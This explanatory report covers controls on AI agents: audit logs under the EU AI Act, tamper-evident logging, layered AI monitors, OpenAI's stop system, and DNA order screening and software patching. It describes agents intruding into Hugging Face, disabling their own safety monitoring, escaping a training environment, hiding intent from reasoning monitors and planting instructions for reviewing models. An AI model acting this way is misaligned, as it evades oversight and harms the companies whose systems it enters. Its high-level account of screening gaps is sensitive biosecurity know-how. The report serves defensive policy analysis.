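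Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, partly because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. How reassuring this is depends on how long agents remain that limited. OpenAI's best retrospective result came from a monitor that reads written reasoning, and newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 depend less on writing their reasoning down. If that trend continues, permissions and isolation will have to stop more of the harmful actions that a monitor now catches in advance.

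## Audit logs under the EU AI Act

An audit log is a record of what a system did, when, and on whose authority. Hugging Face used logs to reconstruct the July 2026 intrusion, and the EU's AI Act will soon require many companies to keep them. A log can limit an agent's autonomy only if someone reads it in time and has the power to stop the agent.

### Which systems must keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that "high-risk" AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system has become dangerous or changed substantially, follow its performance after sale, and monitor it in daily use. The Act defines high-risk systems through two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and police work. Annex I lists product safety laws, so AI that is part of a medical device, for example, can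 also be high-risk.

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose cashiers. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
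| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* reproduces the rule for deployers, who must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the ranking program runs on the software company's servers, the supermarket may control no logs. Flux Point Studios, which publishes a guide to the rules, warns that a system's lifetime often exceeds the cloud contract, so a deployer should not rely entirely on its vendor's logging.

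Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must contain the start and end time of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a regulation postponing them, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* summarises. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation moved the whole block of high-risk obligations, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The proposed changes to privacy law are separate and still under negotiation.

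### General-purpose models and internal systems

The logging duty in Article 12 depends on what a system is for, not on how powerful its underlying model is. If the software company builds its ranking program on a model from OpenAI, the program must keep logs, but no logs are required when the same model answers questions about recipes. Developers of models with systemic risk would need records of some kind to meet their duty to report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to keep automatic logs.

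The Act can cover internal use, because it applies to systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union", so a supermarket that wrote its own ranking program would have to log the program's decisions. But the duty would usually not apply to an AI developer's internal coding agent, since writing software is not on the high-risk list. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, and it excludes military and national security systems altogether. Article 12 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's July hacking test even if the company had run it in Paris after 2027.

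Developers' own policies fill only part of this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with European and Californian law, covers models it has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by the company's models, launched in September 2026 with six reports.

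The logging rule therefore covers a program that ranks cashiers but not an agent that can break into other companies' computers. That scope suits a law written mainly to protect people from unfair or faulty decisions, but it leaves out many of the systems most likely to cause a loss of control.

### What the logs are for

Logs help engineers find faults. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a technical guide to Article 12, describes using them to identify the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and to detect drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance. If the ranking program starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree, an engineer can use the logs to find when this began and check whether the software changed then.

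Logs also help assign responsibility. They might show that the program worked as designed but that a manager at the supermarket had entered the wrong job requirements. They also help rejected applicants who complain to a regulator, because the regulator can ask for the records. Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough, since an applicant might read in a newspaper only a year later that the program was biased.

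Reading the log afterwards is usually good enough for all these purposes. If the supermarket makes a mistake with an applicant in January, it can apologise and reconsider them in March. But an agent that has copied stolen passwords to an outside server may have done irreversible harm within minutes.

The Act contains some of what an autonomy limit needs. Its rule on human oversight requires high-risk systems to let a person interrupt them, with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must also monitor their systems and suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 26*, a summary from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, includes competent human oversight among the deployer's duties. But the Act doesn't set a deadline for reading log entries, so a company could comply with Article 12 and still not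 look at its records until weeks after something went wrong.

A log may also show little about whether human oversight worked. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss failures in how people and AI systems share work. For example, a log might show that a manager clicked "approve" at 14:03, but not that the manager thought a colleague had already checked the request. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight either. A company needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and someone to call when the reviewer can't resolve the problem.

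### Keeping records out of an agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had switched off the system monitoring them (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). An agent with that much access might also be able to edit its own log. Article 12 does not require companies to store logs somewhere the system cannot change them, and the Act's cybersecurity rule focuses on attacks by outsiders.

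A company can protect the log by placing a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway is a separate program that logs each command before carrying it out, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's own report of what it did. The gateway sends every entry to another computer, where the agent has no account and where entries can be added but not changed or deleted.

The company can also make tampering easy to detect. It gives each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

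*h*ₙ = *H*(*entry*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is a standard function whose result changes completely if even one character of the input changes. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controlled the log could recalculate them all. To prevent this, the company can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour. An administrator or chief executive could then no longer secretly rewrite entries more than an hour old, so this control also works against authorised people.

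The fingerprints prove only that nobody has changed the entries. If an agent bypasses the gateway, its actions leave no entry. Reviewers may also see no reason to examine logged actions that look like routine work. The July agents, for instance, left messages for each other through a service for installing software packages.

### How long it takes to read a log

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded events, and it described the intruder as moving through its systems over a weekend. If a person needs 30 seconds to read and understand each event:

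17,000 × 30 seconds = 510,000 seconds ≈ 142 hours

That is almost 18 eight-hour working days. Hugging Face's later report raised the total to 17,613 actions, or about 147 hours of reading. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the report also corrected the campaign's duration, which was about four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

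Over four and a half days, the agents averaged 163 actions an hour. At 30 seconds per action, one person can read 120 an hour, so two people reading around the clock could have kept up. That would take a team of about eight working in shifts. This estimate assumes that the readers already knew which 17,613 actions belonged to the intruder. During the attack, those actions were mixed with all the other activity on Hugging Face's computers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that warning signals existed at the time but that nobody had connected them.

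An AI developer has far more to read. If 10,000 agents each take one action a minute, they produce 600,000 log entries an hour. At 30 seconds per entry, the developer would need 5,000 people reading at all times, or about 21,000 employees working 40-hour weeks. No company would pay for that, and few people could stay alert through a week of mostly harmless entries.

Reading every action is also not always enough, because each step in a harmful sequence might be an ordinary part of the agent's job. For example, an agent may open a file, compress it and upload the result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model built for long tasks that tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring that follows the whole task. To do the same, a human reviewer would have to remember what the agent did hours earlier.

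### When AI systems do the reading

Companies therefore use other AI systems to do most of the reading. At Hugging Face, language models sorted the security alerts, helped staff notice the attack, and later separated real damage from decoys. OpenAI uses several automated layers, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Probes examine a model's internal activity, a second model reviews anything suspicious, and AI investigators look into the remaining cases before people see them.

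OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models use to produce their output. It also says that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other work in which models used tools. A company in a hurry can save money by monitoring fewer agents or using a cheaper reviewer, and an outsider may not be able to tell.

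Layers reduce false alarms, but each layer can also dismiss a real incident. If each of four automated layers forwards 95% of the real incidents that reach it, the people at the end see about 81% of them (0.95⁴). The control depends on how well the reviewing models recognise misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody has seen before.

The usefulness of audit logs also depends on the reviewers resisting manipulation. An agent writes much of the text in its own log, so it could include a false explanation or instructions addressed to the reviewing model. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a company could add a second reviewing model from a different developer, but it would then have to share some very sensitive records.

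A further weakness of monitoring a model's reasoning is that it "can cause a model to hide its intent", according to an earlier OpenAI finding quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has also said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. Records of actions are more dependable here, because an agent that leaves a plan out of its written reasoning still creates a log entry when it opens a file through a well-built gateway.

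### Noticing and stopping

OpenAI has built a central system for stopping models that run on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system fails, so an agent that disabled it would halt its own work. By November 2026, OpenAI was presenting the system as one of its main safeguards.

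The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to act. The time an agent has to do harm is longer:

*total time = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop*

If OpenAI took the full hour that its targets allow for raising and checking a severe alert, and then 35 seconds to stop the agent, the agent would run for 60 minutes and 35 seconds. Cutting the 35 seconds to five would shorten that by less than 1%.

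An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how each step can go wrong. An OpenAI agent got online from a training environment, and an alert went off about 12 minutes after it first succeeded in contacting an outside chatbot. An employee acknowledged the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). If the employee had decided to stop the run as soon as they saw the alert, and a 35-second stop had worked, the run would have ended less than 16 minutes after that first contact.

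In July, the slow step was detection. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came six days after they had left Hugging Face's systems, so stopping them faster after the alert would not have helped.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), written for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that detection is now the bigger weakness. Verma observes that AI developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents. But their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do, and they cannot contain one they have not detected. The July incident supports this argument, while the September incident seems to count against it, because the alert was fast and the response was slow. However, the known cases probably make detection look better than it is, because they exclude incidents that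 nobody has detected.

Stopping a model's output also leaves some of its effects in place. An email it sent has already gone out, and a program it started on someone else's server keeps running. Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it could not stop a copy of a model that had reached another company's computers. Investigators could still use the log to trace where the copy went.

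### The conflict with privacy

A detailed log of an agent's work often contains a lot of personal data. An assistant that answers email handles messages about medical appointments, arguments and job applications, and a complete log would copy them all. Data minimization applies to logs too, so a company may keep this data only as long as it needs it.

The AI Act mostly leaves this conflict to privacy law, which can override the six-month minimum. A company can satisfy both laws more easily by recording less about each event. For example, it could record that the assistant opened message 4,812 at 14:03, without copying the message. Investigators could then prove that the assistant opened the message, but they couldn't check it for an attacker's hidden instructions if the user had since deleted it.

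For business customers who don't want their AI supplier to keep their data, OpenAI and other developers offer "zero data retention", under which they discard each request and its answer after processing. A misuse filter can still check each request as it arrives, but the supplier doesn't have the stored conversations that Anthropic relies on to catch dangerous projects split into small pieces. The customer can keep its own records, but it may have little reason to check them for its own misuse.

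A lawsuit over ChatGPT showed how little control users have over such records once they exist. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to check whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had deleted and that the company would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not keep their output.

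The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld that order in January 2026. The publishers had a reasonable need for evidence, but a company that stores conversations to catch criminals or rogue agents cannot promise that they will be used only for that purpose, because a hostile government could demand them just as the court did.

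### Short storage, few readers and summaries

Deleting logs early reduces the damage from a leak or a court order, but it can also destroy evidence of a slow attack. OpenAI's investigators connected the company's own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. A six-month log would have included both the unauthorised internet access in late May, when the problem first appeared, and the alarm of 27 June. A 30-day log would have begun on 20 June and missed the unauthorised access.

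A company can get much of the benefit of both by storing different records for different lengths of time. It might delete the text of conversations after 30 days, keep the list of an agent's commands for a year, and keep everything about a session its monitor flags as suspicious until an investigation ends. But if the monitor misses a suspicious session, the company deletes the evidence that could have revealed the mistake.

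Limiting who can read the logs is usually worth doing because it reduces safety very little. The company can encrypt them, require two people to approve access, and record every search an employee makes. This protects users from a curious employee, but not from a court or from managers who can change the access rules. The company should also decide in advance who may open the logs outside working hours, because a responder who has to wait for a lawyer's approval may lose the time gained by a fast alert.

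Aggregate analysis hides individual conversations. Anthropic has described a system called Clio that uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones. To protect privacy, it shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. This can reveal fraud spread over hundreds of accounts. It is much less suitable for detecting loss of control, because a single agent looking for a way out of its test environment would be one case among millions, and the minimum size would hide it.

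Logging conflicts much less with privacy inside an AI developer's test environment. An agent solving invented hacking problems handles almost no customer data, so a developer can record every command and keep the record for years without exposing anyone's private information. Internal coding agents are a harder case because they may read staff messages, but a company can tell its employees about the logging and keep the agents out of personal mailboxes. Privacy is therefore a weak reason for developers not to log their most dangerous experiments in full, though the AI Act doesn't require them to do so.

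## DNA order screening and software repair

Some defences make an attack harder to carry out without changing AI systems. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse to ship part of a dangerous virus, and a software maker can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Neither company needs to know whether the attacker used AI, or which model.

### How a DNA supplier checks an order

Biologists routinely order DNA over the internet. They send a supplier a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the supplier builds the molecule and mails it. Someone trying to build a virus could use the same service, because many viral genomes are short. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, compared with 3 billion in the human genome.

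A careful supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. Its staff also check who the customer is and, if the software finds a match, whether the customer has a good reason for the order. These checks might let a vaccine laboratory buy a piece of the Ebola virus, but they should stop an unknown buyer. However, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, describes how its team had a short Ebola fragment shipped to a coworking space without facing any questions.

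The paper's team and its partners assessed more than 200 other points where governments could intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and an order for DNA reveals much more about the buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes does.

Checking sequences costs very little, and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up their employers, publications and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study in which customer checks cost $14.04 each with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

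### Which rules bind suppliers

American guidance on screening DNA orders began in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

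Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

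The policy still doesn't cover privately funded buyers. They carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A California law applies no matter who funds the buyer. It sets fines of up to $5,000 a day for suppliers that make or sell DNA in the state without following the 2024 federal framework, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). The law will keep requiring the 2024 version, which the federal government has just replaced.

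Other countries are further behind. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that Britain has voluntary guidance, a bill in New Zealand has stalled, and China and India have no national policy.

| Place | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
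| California | Suppliers that make or sell DNA in the state | Signed in September 2026, with some duties delayed to October 2027 |
| European Union | All suppliers | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Suppliers | Stalled bill |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | Voluntary guidance since 2024 |

Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for it, as did leaders of American DNA companies. The AI companies give up little by supporting it, since the duties would fall on DNA suppliers. The DNA companies that already screen would benefit, because rivals that don't screen would lose their cost advantage.

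### How many suppliers screen

Estimates of screening coverage differ widely. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. But IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* says that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen, includes roughly 80% of the industry.

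The two figures probably measure different things. When five companies founded the consortium, they estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. A few large companies can make most of the world's synthetic genes while hundreds of small ones don't screen orders. Some of the 700 may also screen without advertising it. The number of companies that don't screen matters more to an attacker than their combined capacity, because one small supplier may be enough.

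Even suppliers that promise to screen orders may do it badly. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. IFP says that experts hotly debated the method, but that unpublished studies also found current screening inadequate against a determined buyer.

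IFP argues that screening can work well even if only some suppliers do it, as long as attackers cannot tell which ones. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

Suppose an attacker needs five orders and picks five suppliers at random. If 80% of suppliers screen and each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders, each order has a 28% chance of getting through, and the chance that all five get through is about 0.2%. If only 10% of suppliers screen, that chance rises to 62%. But an attacker who knows of one supplier that never screens can place all five orders there, however many others screen.

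IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen. California's law requires suppliers to post a statement of compliance on a public website. This helps regulators, but it could also help an attacker identify foreign companies that haven't posted one.

### Sequences the software does not recognise

Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. People can use AI design tools to change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used such tools to redesign dangerous proteins, then ran the results through the screening software that suppliers use. The software missed many of them. After developers updated the software, it caught far more, though still not all. The team did not make any of the proteins, so the study could not show how many would have worked.

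In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) describes a harder test in which redesigned sequences were cut into short pieces. Two of four recently updated programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 letters, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Defenders kept up in both studies, but researchers had thought of the tricks first and reported them to the defenders.

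Supporters of screening also question how long it will remain effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes DNA screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because laboratories have better ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. They add that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated, and that Sentinel Bio would give screening lower priority if it became much less effective.

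Some routes to a dangerous pathogen avoid DNA suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without building it from scratch, and that the new American policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use (reported in 王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so there is also little real experience to learn from.

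### Finding and repairing software flaws

Software repair is a similar defence against hacking. Someone finds a flaw and shows how an attacker could use it. The software's maker then writes, tests and releases a correction, called a patch. Each organisation that runs the software remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. In March 2017, for example, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

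AI can help most with finding flaws and writing patches. Early access to a strong model, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, gives software makers a head start on both. Early access does less for a hospital that has to install the patches and schedule every restart around patient care.

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Suppose a hospital installs patches every 30 days, and software makers release them at random times in between. If attackers need 21 days to turn a patch into a working attack, each flaw leaves the hospital open to attack for about 1.4 days on average. If AI cuts those 21 days to two, the average rises to about 13 days, even though the hospital installs patches as often as before.

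The hospital could install every patch the day it comes out, but then it would have little time to check whether the patch breaks anything. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US National Security Agency had an outage in November 2026. The director of national intelligence attributed it to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found.

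Repair also takes people's time, because someone has to check each reported flaw. Some reports from AI tools are false alarms, as happened when Claude Mythos Preview was used on curl. A large bank can pay people to sort through such reports, but volunteers maintain much of the software that banks depend on.

### Human attackers and AI attackers

A good sequence check returns the same result for a virus fragment whether the order comes from a terrorist, a government scientist or an AI system that has escaped its operators. A software patch prevents all of them from exploiting the flaw it fixes. Unlike most misuse filters, these defences also work against someone running a stolen or open-weight model.

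The rest of the screening system relies more on the attacker being human. IFP expects screening to deter some attackers and expose others to the police, as well as block dangerous orders. The threat of prison would not deter an AI system, which could patiently research which suppliers check customers least. It could also invent a company, as the people behind the influenza test did. But it would still need someone to receive the parcel and do the laboratory work, or an automated laboratory that would accept the job, and each of these provides another opportunity for a check.

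Governments are harder to stop. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA, and an intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can keep it secret instead of reporting it to the software's maker.

Neither defence limits what an AI system can do or requires it to get approval for anything. After a supplier rejects an order, the model that designed the sequence can design another, and an agent that finds one server patched can try the next. These defences also don't prevent an agent from causing harm with access its operators have given it. For example, an agent that a company allows to make payments can send money to the wrong account without exploiting a software flaw.

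### Why restrictions weaken as AI gets cheaper

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a sequence. A developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the first harm occurs, and further damage follows. Data filtering and tiered access act on the first two steps. Adaptation, which includes defences like DNA order screening and software repair, is meant to reduce the damage at the later steps, once the ability has spread.

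Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. DNA screening helps avoid a biological attack by denying the attacker a necessary material. Patching defends a power company's computers against an attack already under way. If the attack succeeds, spare equipment and a rapid repair plan can remedy some of the damage.

The case for adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of training. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at this rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight. One company's claim is weak evidence for such a long projection, but the amount of computation needed for a given result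 has also fallen, which supports the same trend and makes compute thresholds less effective.

A restriction on a fixed level of ability therefore has to cover more and more developers. If training a model costs $100 million, a government might need to watch a dozen companies, but at $10,000 it would need to watch small businesses and private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider monitoring on that scale impractical and undesirable. Some of those developers would leave out safeguards, and some would work in countries that don't require any. Restricting only the most capable models at a given time may remain feasible, because few developers can afford to train them.

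### Toner against nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious actors. This proposal, which borrows the term "nonproliferation" from nuclear weapons policy, has three parts: tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into AI systems.

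The best argument for restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities is that one successful attack could kill millions of people, and some defences take years to build. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet IFP notes that poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. If AI could let a small group engineer a pandemic before better defences are ready, restricting access may be the only protection.

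Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agreed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society could not yet reliably stop them. But she thinks restricting access indefinitely would fail and would seriously damage freedom.

The argument rests on the same fall in costs. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI is more like this imaginary uranium than the real kind. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop just a couple of years later.

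Toner would instead use what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when we learn that the best models will soon have a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, develop broader vaccines, screen DNA orders and help power companies improve their security. She supports temporary restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the open release of new abilities. Better forecasts would also lengthen it by starting it earlier.

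Progress since then somewhat supports the worry that adaptation is too slow. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. The American screening policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and it will not cover privately funded buyers. If such abilities spread within a couple of years, as Toner expects, they will be widely available before the defence is in place. This strengthens the case for delaying access but doesn't show that anyone could prevent it permanently.

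The two strategies are closer than they sound. Toner has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much surveillance a government should accept to keep restricting an ability once it becomes cheap.

Toner does not think adaptation would necessarily be enough if AI advanced very quickly and several new threats arrived at once. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply adaptation to loss of control, but in their example people gradually hand more decisions to AI. A society that notices this may have years to take some decisions back. A sudden takeover might leave no time to adapt. Toner considers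 chip export controls more realistic for limiting who can build the most advanced systems than for keeping a fixed level of AI capability away from terrorists.
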